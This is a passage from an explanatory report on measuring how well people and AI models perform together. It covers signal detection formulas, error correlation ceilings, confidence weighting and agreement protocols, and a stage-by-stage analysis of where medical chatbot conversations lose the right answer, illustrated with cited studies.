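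It also sounds 129 times per 1,000 checks instead of 62. An operator with other work may not be able to examine that many alarms properly, which could easily erase the advantage of four errors. Sorkin and Woods therefore advise designers to consider the operator's workload when choosing the setting.

### How a person should respond to the alarm

In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin published the contingent criterion model, which describes an operator who takes account of an alarm. The machine judges first. After a yes, the person needs less evidence to agree that something is wrong, and after a no, the person needs more. The person's sensitivity stays the same. If *H* stands for hit rates and *F* for false alarm rates, the pair's rates are

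*H*(pair) = *H*(aid) × *H*(person after yes) + [1 − *H*(aid)] × *H*(person after no)

*F*(pair) = *F*(aid) × *F*(person after yes) + [1 − *F*(aid)] × *F*(person after no).

*Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment, also gives the best criterion after each answer from the aid. If *p* is the chance of a signal given that answer, and mistakes in both directions are equally costly, the person should use

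*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / *d'*.

When a person is much weaker than an aid that gives only yes or no, even perfect behaviour by the person adds almost nothing. For example, a person with a *d'* of 1 is right 69% of the time, and an aid with a *d'* of 3 is right 93% of the time. After a yes from the aid, the person's criterion should drop to −2.6. The person then overrules only about 2% of the aid's wrong yes answers, and fewer than one in 1,000 of its right ones. Over 10,000 cases, the pair gets about three more right than the aid alone.

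### Seven ways to combine two judgements

The pair can do better if the aid also shows how strong its evidence is. Suppose the person and the aid each express their evidence as a number with a standard deviation of 1, and their errors are independent. If the pair multiplies the person's number by *a* and the aid's by *b* and adds the results, its sensitivity is

*d'*(pair) = (*a* *d'*₁ + *b* *d'*₂) / √(*a*² + *b*²).

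The top of the fraction is how far apart the totals for signal and noise lie on average, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the total. The result is largest when each weight is proportional to that member's *d'*, which gives

*d'*(pair) = √(*d'*₁² + *d'*₂²).

With equal weights, it is (*d'*₁ + *d'*₂) / √2.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance against these two rules and five others. (The archived manuscript omits the squares from the formula for optimal weighting and misprints the pair's false alarm rate in the contingent criterion model.) The table applies the rules to the same person and aid, with signals in half the cases.

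| Rule | How the pair decides | *d'* | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds the evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 3.16 | 94% |
| Best contingent criterion | The person shifts the criterion ideally after each yes or no | 3.00 | 93% |
| Best decides | The more sensitive member decides every case | 3.00 | 93% |
| Equal weighting | Adds the evidence with equal weights | 2.83 | 92% |
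| Probability matching | The person accepts the aid's answer 93% of the time, at random | 2.76 | 92% |
| No only if both answer no | Either member can trigger a yes | 2.41 | 81% |
| Coin flip | A coin settles each disagreement | 1.77 | 81% |

Equal weighting does worse here than the aid alone. It beats the stronger member only if the weaker member's *d'* is more than about 41% of the stronger's. The last two rows have the same share of right answers but different values of *d'*. Letting either member trigger a yes produces 98% hits and 35% false alarms, so the pair is heavily biased towards yes, a bias that *d'* doesn't measure. A report should therefore give the hit and false alarm rates as well.

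The best rule in the table improves on the aid by only one point, so a hospital with staff and software like these would need a very large trial to detect synergy. A pair can gain much more when its members have similar ability. If both had a *d'* of 2, optimal weighting would raise accuracy from 84% for either member alone to 92% for the pair.

### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with 113 people in all. Participants judged whether pictures of random orange and blue dots contained more orange or blue. In each picture, 52% of the dots were likely to be one colour. After practising both ways, participants judged 100 pictures alone and 100 with an aid, and learned after each picture whether they were right. The researchers told them that the aid was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence,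 and in one of those two, participants scored points for right answers.

On average, participants working alone had about 82% hits and 14% false alarms, a *d'* of about 2. With the aid, optimal weighting would have raised their *d'* to about 3.6, or 96% right, but they got about 90% right. The aid raised their *d'* by 0.54, which left it 1.00 below optimal weighting. Their *d'* was also 0.29 below what they would have achieved by letting the better member of the pair decide every time, which for most of them would have meant copying the aid.

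The numbers for strength of evidence made no detectable difference. Participants could have used them in a simple strategy, such as following the aid when its number was high and overruling it otherwise, but seem to have ignored them. Points didn't clearly help either.

Probability matching came closest to predicting the participants' sensitivity, but they probably weren't using it, because their bias towards yes or no after the aid's answer didn't match its predictions. Two other explanations fitted almost equally well. People may have accepted the aid's answer at random, at rates that varied widely between them, or they may have shifted their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should. Bartlett and McCarley favour the second explanation, partly because it assumes some consistency between people and partly because other experiments have found similarly small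 shifts.

The participants were mostly students looking at dots. The aid's evidence was also generated separately from the pictures, so its errors were independent of the participants' errors. A real model that reads the same scan as the radiologist would offer less room for improvement.

The shortfall from optimal performance grows as aids improve. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People used the worst aid almost optimally, because the best strategy is largely to ignore it, but used the better ones very inefficiently. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied both the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 people. Performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was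 hardest. They conclude that people fail to rely more on an aid as it improves or as they need it more.

This is consistent with the results with nurses and radiologists, because people can follow an aid too rarely and still follow it on the wrong cases, as the doctor in the 100-case example did. Participants in the dot experiments underused the aid even though they knew how accurate it was and could watch it succeed. Publishing a model's accuracy may therefore not be enough to get people to rely on it appropriately.

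### What shared errors cost

Many tasks have more than two possible answers and no obvious scale of evidence. An evaluator can still calculate a ceiling on the pair's performance from which cases the person and the model each get wrong alone. A perfect chooser, who always picks the right answer if either has it, fails only when both are wrong.

Suppose the person is wrong in 30% of cases and the model in 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of cases, and the ceiling is 94%. Usually they aren't independent, because a blurred scan or a misleading referral letter causes trouble for both. Error correlation, *ρ*, measures the overlap:

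*ρ* = [*P*(both wrong) − *e*₁*e*₂] / √[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)],

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates. Rearranging it gives

*P*(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)].

With these error rates, the square root is 0.183. An error correlation of 0.5 therefore adds about nine percentage points to the 6%, so both members are wrong in about 15% of cases and the ceiling falls to 85%.

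| Error correlation | Both wrong | Ceiling | Room above the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 94% | 14 points |
| 0.25 | 11% | 89% | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 15% | 85% | 5 points |
| 0.76 | 20% | 80% | None |

In the last row, the person is wrong every time the model is, so they can't correct any of its errors. The person's accuracy and the model's accuracy each stay the same throughout the table, so we can't work out the pair's best possible accuracy from their separate scores.

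The ceiling is also optimistic, because part of the gap between it and a pair's score comes from lucky answers that no method could pick out. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will both be wrong a quarter of the time, so their ceiling is 75%, even though nobody could use their answers to beat 50%. In the earlier example of a person at 69% and an aid at 93%, a perfect chooser would score 98%, but optimal weighting reaches only 94%.

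*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured the best a person and an AI could do together on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Three online workers answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

| | Share of questions |
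|---|---|
| People right | 62.5% |
| Anthropic's Sonnet model right | 65.3% |
| People right, model wrong | 12.7% |
| Model right, people wrong | 15.5% |
| At least one right | 78.0% |

If their errors had been independent, the ceiling would have been about 87%. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks that were hard for models and where people also made mistakes, so more ordinary questions might leave less room for improvement. Three workers voting may also be more accurate than the one person in a pair.

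They then tried to get closer to the 78% by having a computer choose between the two answers, mainly based on confidence. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and form of assistance, even the best rule for each, picked with hindsight, averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, but that was not enough to reliably identify the questions where the people's answer should be chosen.

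People's errors overlapped more with the model's when they saw its work. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% when they saw up to three of its candidate answers. There was a similar drop with a different form of help from Google's Gemini. The researchers caution that these comparisons between conditions don't prove that the help caused the drop. Still, an evaluator should calculate the ceiling from answers that people give before seeing the model's, then check how much of the difference remains when they work together.

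### Would a second model do as well?

An organisation might prefer a second model to a person because it costs less and answers faster, but its errors are likely to overlap more with the first model's. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports a larger gap in a test of whether people and models could detect synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. Four models' right and wrong answers correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with each other, but only at 0.26 to 0.34 with people's.

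Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both erred, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate or came from the same developer. A second model can still be useful if it is much more accurate than the available people, but its agreement with the first is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions would be.

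Low overlap between errors isn't sufficient either. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), two specially trained models together judged 56 of 89 management research pitches correctly (62.9%), and the majority of a panel of experts judged 37 correctly. The models and the experts were both wrong on 20, almost exactly the number expected from independent errors. Always choosing the correct judgment when they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 77.5%, a gain of only 13 pitches over the models alone. A rule for when to follow the experts would have to select those 13 while avoiding the 32 where the models were right and the experts wrong.

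### Combining confidence

If both members are more confident when they are right, confidence can help settle disagreements. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,200 photographs of objects such as bears, ovens and bicycles, each distorted to four different degrees. The 145 participants chose among 16 labels and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition models gave a probability for every label. A statistical model learned how confidence related to accuracy for each kind of judge, human or machine, and then combined the answers of two judges at a time.

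Confidence in the various labels had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. This is a correlation between amounts of evidence, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the error correlations above. For a question with two answers, the best possible sensitivity when the evidence has a correlation of *r* is

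*d'*(pair) = √[(*d'*₁² + *d'*₂² − 2*r* *d'*₁ *d'*₂) / (1 − *r*²)].

Two judges with a *d'* of 2 would each be right 84% of the time alone. Together they could be right 92% of the time if *r* were zero, 88% if it were 0.4 and 86% if it were 0.7. A person with a *d'* of 1 and an aid with a *d'* of 3 would do no better together than the aid alone if *r* were one third.

A person and a machine often did better together than two people or two machines, even when one of them was clearly weaker. But the two had to be fairly close in accuracy, and a person combined with the weakest network sometimes did worse than two people. Steyvers and colleagues also use "complementarity" to mean doing better than two people or two machines, which differs from synergy as defined here.

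Confidence mattered most when the photographs were hard. On the most distorted ones, the full method was right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70.1% without the machine's confidence and to 73.8% without the person's. Collecting a rating of low, medium or high takes almost no effort, so an evaluator may as well do it.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found that a much simpler method worked at least as well. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, to learn how much weight to give each judge's confidence. In one test, neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models tried to tell real summaries of research from versions with altered results. Adding a person improved any team of models, even though the models were slightly more accurate than the people. When the method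 ignored confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped. The models are now old, and the researchers chose them and the test cases partly to keep the models' accuracy close to the experts'. They acknowledge that a person would add less to a much better model.

In both studies, a computer made the final decision using data on each judge's past performance. The results therefore show how much useful information the two sets of answers contain, but a person looking at a model's answer may use much less of it. An evaluator can fit the regression to half the cases, test it on the rest, and use its score as a benchmark. If the doctor with the model scores 78% and the regression scores 86%, a better interface or more training might close that eight-point gap. The remaining gap between the regression's score and the ceiling may be impossible to close.

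### Why honest confidence is not enough

It isn't safe to follow whichever member of the pair is more confident, even if both are calibrated, meaning that they are right 90% of the time when they are 90% sure, and so on. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Here is a case with 35 patients.

| Patients | Doctor's judgement | Model's judgement | Truth |
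|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Ill, 90% sure | Ill, 90% sure | Ill |
| 3 | Ill, 90% sure | Healthy, 60% sure | Healthy |
| 3 | Healthy, 60% sure | Ill, 90% sure | Healthy |
| 2 | Healthy, 60% sure | Healthy, 60% sure | Ill |

Both members are perfectly calibrated. The doctor is 90% sure about 30 patients and correct for 27 of them, and 60% sure about the other 5 and correct for 3. The same is true of the model. Each is correct for 30 of the 35 patients, or 86%. But if the pair follows its more confident member, it gets all six disagreements wrong and is correct for only 27 patients, or 77%. Averaging their probabilities gives the same result.

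The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or no. If a rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as the less accurate member, it must always follow the same member, except in ties and when another member is completely certain (99% sure is not enough). This is because a member can be right 90% of the time overall but much less often when another member disagrees.

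The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't imply that pairs usually fail. It also describes a rule that uses only the probabilities, whereas a doctor can examine the patient again. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the theorem. One is for the person and the model to make independent errors, but nobody can ensure that they will. The other is to have data on how the two perform together. Anyone with records of these 35 patients would notice that the less confident member was right in every disagreement, and a rule based on that pattern would be correct for 33 of them.

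Often no such records exist, because the model is new or the task is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person can be sure of benefiting from a model's forecasts without knowing exactly how good they are. In their basic model, where errors follow bell curves, the person can guarantee an improvement on working alone only if

*γ* < *δ* × *v*.

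Here *γ* is the largest covariance between the two members' errors that the person considers possible, *δ* is the smallest covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. The condition holds if the model's forecasts have some minimum covariance with the truth and the errors aren't positively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, the model has to be better or the person worse for the condition to hold. A skilled forecaster with little noise may therefore find it hardest to justify using a model whose quality is uncertain.

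Byun and Wilder found that people's errors were positively correlated with language models' errors on real forecasting and social science questions. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Byun and Wilder suggest that developers should train and evaluate models partly on how much they add to what people already know.

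### Exchanging predictions until both agree

So far, each member has given one judgement, but in real work the doctor and the model can respond to each other. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple version of this exchange. The model gives a probability, the doctor replies with another, the model revises its figure, and they continue until the two figures are close. They later learn the outcome and move on to the next patient.

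The result depends on what Collina and colleagues call conversation calibration, which requires each member's figure to be right on average given the figure the other has just stated. For example, among the patients for whom the model gives 70% after the doctor says 40%, 70% should be ill. Ordinary calibration doesn't require this. In the example of the 35 patients, none is ill when the doctor is 90% sure of illness and the model leans towards healthy, so to be conversation-calibrated the doctor would have to learn to lower the 90% sharply after seeing the model's figure.

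If both members meet this condition over a long enough run of cases, then in all but a share *δ* of them they come within *ε* of each other after at most

1 / (*ε*²*δ*)

messages. Their final figures also have a lower average squared error than either member's first figure, and longer conversations bring larger improvements. Collina and colleagues provide an efficient method for making any predictive model meet its side of the condition.

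The guaranteed limit is 1,000 messages for the two to come within ten percentage points of each other in 90% of cases. If they exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, the limit is 1 / (*εδ*), or 100 messages for the same values, where *ε* now measures how much worse each member thinks the other's choice is. Actual conversations might be much shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

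The condition on the doctor is the bigger problem. It is weaker than perfect rationality, but a doctor would still need many similar cases and reliable feedback to meet it. The dot experiments suggest that people adjust too little even with feedback after every answer. A doctor who gives in to avoid an argument would also reach agreement quickly, but without adding any information.

A follow-up, *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), shows that if two perfectly rational reasoners start from the same assumptions and exchange predictions until they agree, they predict at least as well as the best linear formula based on everything either of them knows. They don't have to share the underlying facts.

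### Answers that neither member had

All these calculations start from judgements the members already have, or from numbers and choices passed between them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) state in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that their analysis excludes dialogue in which the members produce new answers. The ceiling from shared errors also excludes such dialogue, since it counts every case where both members start out wrong as lost.

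In the late appeal, the lawyer and the model might both first answer that the wrong address is a good reason to extend the deadline. The model then asks when the client first saw the court's decision. The lawyer doesn't know, phones the client and learns that a neighbour delivered the letter in time. Both now give the right advice, which neither would have given alone, so the pair has exceeded a ceiling calculated from their first answers. An evaluator can record how often a conversation turns two wrong answers into a right one, and report those cases separately from the ones where one member was right from the start.

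## Finding where a conversation loses the right answer

A model that gives the right answer when an evaluator supplies all the facts may still leave a real user with the wrong one. The pair's final score shows that something went wrong, but not where. For a person to benefit from what a model can do, four things have to happen:

1. The person tells the model enough.
2. The model gives the right answer.
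3. The person recognises that it is right.
4. The person acts on it.

The remedy depends on the stage at which the right answer is lost. The model could ask about symptoms that patients leave out, but more questions won't help if patients overlook the right diagnosis in a long reply. An evaluator who has mapped the information flow therefore needs to count the failures at each stage.

### Ten medical problems and three chatbots

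Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

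Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The scenarios contained details that didn't matter, so participants had to work out what to mention.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. A response counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

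The models did very well when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly.

| Share naming at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in a real conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |

Chatbot users named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in 47%, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and its odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). People therefore understood their symptoms less well with a chatbot than with their usual sources.

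Chatbot users chose the right care in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Much of the error on this task came from the models, which chose correctly only 56.3% of the time even with the full scenario.

### How much was lost at each stage

On average, the share of cases with a relevant condition fell by 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's answer. As proportions, the models mentioned a relevant condition 72% as often in conversation as they did alone, and users named one about half as often as the models had mentioned one:

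0.949 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34.

This suggests that getting users to pick up the relevant conditions the models mention would help more than getting the models to mention them more often. If the models had mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, but users still named one only half as often as the models did, the pairs would have reached about 48%, roughly level with the control group. If users had instead picked up every relevant mention the models did make, the pairs would have reached 69%. Both figures assume that fixing one stage leaves the other unchanged.

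The 50% figure probably overstates how well users pick out good advice, because some of them may have thought of a relevant condition that the model never mentioned. But counting any mention of a relevant condition as a success is lenient on the model. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were relevant. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant. Someone who picked from the models' suggestions at random would have scored 34%, so users did barely better than chance at choosing from lists that were mostly wrong.

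The model that did best at one stage didn't necessarily do best at the next. Command R+ had the lowest score when tested alone and the highest in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but an evaluator who measured only one stage could have chosen a different best model depending on the stage.

The published percentages don't isolate the fourth stage. A person might correctly suspect bleeding around the brain and still decide to lie down. An evaluator could measure this stage by counting how many of the people who named the right condition also chose the right care.

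### What the transcripts showed

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Users later added more symptoms in seven of those 16, either unprompted or because the model asked, but never did in the other nine.

Some of the failures came from the models. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended calling both a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency line. Two users described a suspected brain bleed in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

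The way users asked questions also shaped the answers. Several asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. Two seem to have trusted the model because it seemed like a person, and one of them remarked that it seemed confident. Another user held back information to test the model's suggestions. A coder who saw only the missing symptom might wrongly mark this as carelessness.

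There were successes too, in which users steered the model away from a mistake.

### Coding a set of conversations

An evaluator can turn this kind of reading into a repeatable procedure. The table adapts it to the four stages.

| Stage | What the coder decides | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | Could a doctor name the condition from the person's messages alone? | The opening message, then all the person's messages |
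| Answering | Did the model name it as its main suggestion, as one of several, or not at all? Did it later drop it? | The model's messages |
| Recognising | Does the person include it when asked what they think is wrong? | A written answer or short interview afterwards |
| Acting | Does the person's decision fit the condition? | The choice of care |

Coders should mark every stage, even after an earlier one has failed. If each failed conversation is counted only under its earliest failure, the losses at each stage add up to the total number of failed conversations. The later marks show what would probably still go wrong if the earliest failure were fixed. Conversations where the person reached the right answer without the model's help need a separate code, or they will make people look better at recognising good advice than they are.

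Coders should judge the first two stages without seeing the patient's final answer. If they know it was wrong, they may think the patient's messages were vaguer than they were. A doctor who hasn't read the scenario can check the first judgement by trying to diagnose the patient from the messages.

How many conversations to read depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Thirty are enough to discover common problems and draft the codes, but not to measure them. The margin of error for a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen conversations is roughly

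1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*].

For 16 out of 30 conversations, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. It falls to about 10 points with 100 conversations and 5 with 400. Finding rare failures also requires reading more conversations. If a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations, a sample of 30 has a 45% chance of containing an example, compared with 95% for a sample of 150.

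A sensible plan is to draft the codes on 30 conversations, finalize them, and then code at least 100 new conversations chosen at random. Reading extra failures can help explain what went wrong, but the percentages must exclude them.

### Checking that two coders agree

Two people should code the same conversations independently. Their raw agreement can mislead, because two coders who rarely use a code will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

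*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of conversations on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance.

Suppose each coder marks 60 of 100 opening messages as complete, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so kappa is 0.79. Now suppose each marks 5 of the 100 conversations as containing dangerous advice, and they agree on 94. Chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is only 0.37. The coders agree more often about dangerous advice, but only two conversations were marked by both.

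*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the whole procedure well. Two researchers developed six codes for 254 written requests that users made after reading a model's answer, then each coded all the requests separately. Kappa was 0.98 for correctly identifying an error in the answer, but 0.76 for claiming an error that wasn't there. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and reported kappa for every code, which showed the weaker codes that an overall average would have hidden.

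A language model can do much of the coding once people have checked its work on a sample. *VeriSim* (2026), a system for testing medical AI on simulated patients, compared a model's ratings with those of human evaluators, who rated 300 conversations. Agreement between them had a kappa of 0.87 on whether the simulated patient stuck to the facts of the case and 0.77 on how faithfully it reproduced flaws in patients' communication. Both values were only slightly below the agreement between two people. It may be harder to tell from a transcript whether a real patient recognised a diagnosis, so the evaluator should ask the patient.

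### When the model never gives the answer

The stages can fail in different proportions on other tasks. In *ChatBench*, people used a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. GPT-4o had answered some of these questions correctly in all 50 attempts on its own, but more than 300 conversations about them ended with the user choosing a wrong answer.

GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. It had given a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of the same conversations, the user's first real prompt did not closely reword the original question. Many users asked a related question that left out something essential, such as a number needed for the calculation.

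So most of these losses happened before the user had a right answer to recognise. In the medical experiment, however, the model had mentioned a relevant condition in at least half of the failed conversations. The task may explain some of this difference, since matching a clear answer to one of four options is easier than picking a diagnosis from a list of possibilities. A result about where one kind of conversation fails may not hold for another.

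People also sometimes reached the right answer to questions that the model usually got wrong alone. When the user ended up right on a question that the model alone answered correctly less than 10% of the time, GPT-4o had given the correct answer during the conversation in 49% of cases and Llama-3.1-8b in 43%. The users' prompts may have helped the models reach it.

### Scoring the process as well as the answer

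Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluations at Work*, propose scoring how a conversation unfolds. They divide a complex job into subtasks and map how each depends on the others. They then measure how much of the model's material the person uses, based on similar meaning, shared words and matching numbers. They also measure how coherent the replies are, how many subtasks a single turn mixes, and how far the model's information is from what the person already knows (the "information frontier").

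The researchers tried this on a financial valuation task. People who used more of the model's material generally produced better work, but incoherent replies, too many subtasks at once and unfamiliar information reduced the benefit. The researchers suggest that a model that introduces new ideas unprompted may therefore make the work worse.

This could give an evaluator evidence long before a project has a final result. However, the amount of material someone uses is a poor measure of success by itself, because a person who copies a wrong valuation in full would get a high usage score. The evaluator still has to record whether the material was correct, as with the measures of reliance on wrong advice.

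Lepine and colleagues also argue that when people and AI work together on complex tasks, nobody can cleanly attribute the result to either one, which is a problem for any breakdown by stages. For example, a patient may leave out a symptom because they are careless or because the model never asked. A stage-by-stage count avoids this problem if it records only the stage where the information was lost. Finding the cause takes an experiment, such as randomly assigning some patients to a model that asks.

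### Whether exams and simulated patients can replace people

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Some of the comparisons rest on few questions, with only six about tinnitus, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

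The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated users. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real people.

The researchers also tested whether simulated patients and real people found the same scenarios hard. A regression slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than another, real people did too. For naming a condition, the slopes for the three models were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. For choosing care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33.

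The slopes for care may understate how well the simulated patients distinguish hard scenarios from easy ones. Simulated patients were either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. If they score 0% on hard scenarios and 100% on easy ones while people score 30% and 60%, the slope is only 0.3, even though the simulation has sorted the scenarios perfectly. Such a simulation could still help an evaluator choose cases, but its scores would be a poor guide to how many patients will go to hospital when they should.

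### Training a simulated user on real conversations

*ChatBench* trained GPT-4o on its participants' conversations, split into steps, to try to make a better simulated user. The simulator learned to write the person's first message from the question alone, each later message from the conversation so far, and finally the answer the person chose. The training used 237 questions, and the test used 159 others.

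The table shows how closely three methods predicted which questions real people would get right with each model's help, measured as a correlation.

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user without training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without training, the simulated user predicted results less well than testing the model alone. It couldn't reproduce human mistakes, so it predicted perfect scores on far too many questions. Training helped a great deal, but for Llama the trained simulator beat the standalone test by only 0.04. Its predictions were still off by an average of 15 to 17 percentage points per question. It also learned from people answering the same kinds of question, so it may do worse with patients or lawyers.

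Two papers help explain why untrained simulators do too well. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, which gave all the relevant information at the start and cooperated when the agent made mistakes. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people, and used polite expressions about twice as often. Telling the simulated users to be less polite fixed only part of the mismatch.

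These habits remove failures at the first stage. An evaluator can reintroduce those failures by making simulated patients communicate less clearly. When *VeriSim* did this, the scores of three medical models fell by 15.6 to 22.4 points. This is a useful stress test, but the evaluator still needs data from people to know how much confusion is realistic.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) chose its simulator by asking five experts to rate the realism of six candidate models without knowing which was which. Such ratings can rule out a bad simulator, but a simulated patient who sounds convincing might still notice every correct diagnosis. It would be better to check the simulator at each stage against a few hundred real conversations, because one that matches only the final score may make different mistakes from real users. In the medical scenarios, the simulator should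 open with partial information about half the time and miss many of the relevant conditions that the model mentions.

Simulation is best used to find faults before people take part, as in the cheaper tiers of testing that Kulveit and colleagues propose. *SIM-UT* (2026) built simulated patients from real conversations in Kenya, South Africa and India, and local teams checked them. Its developers still call for live monitoring, because real conversations are longer and more varied.

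### Models that ask more questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind current ones. But one co-author, a family doctor, says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

The evidence from newer systems is mixed, and much of it comes from studies without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that the health chatbot, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test forced the chatbot to pick a letter and stopped it from asking clarifying questions. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that triage was 6.4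 points more accurate with messages written the way patients write. Neither study had human participants, so neither could show what a patient would have concluded.

Asking questions should help most at the first stage, and doctors have long relied on it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper argues that evaluators should separately test how a vague complaint becomes a problem the model can work on.

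*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this with real users. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses. All four interviewers were significantly more accurate than the user-led version. The two based on doctors' standard questions included the right diagnosis in their top five 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the two that chose their own questions. The reported average gain over the user-led version was 27.57%, which implies that the user-led version was about 47% accurate if the gain is in percentage points, or 59% if it is relative.

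The study took its correct answers from diagnoses that participants said a clinician had given them, and only 1,228 participants reported one. More importantly, it scored the model's list rather than what users believed afterwards, so it provides strong evidence about the first two stages but none about the last two.

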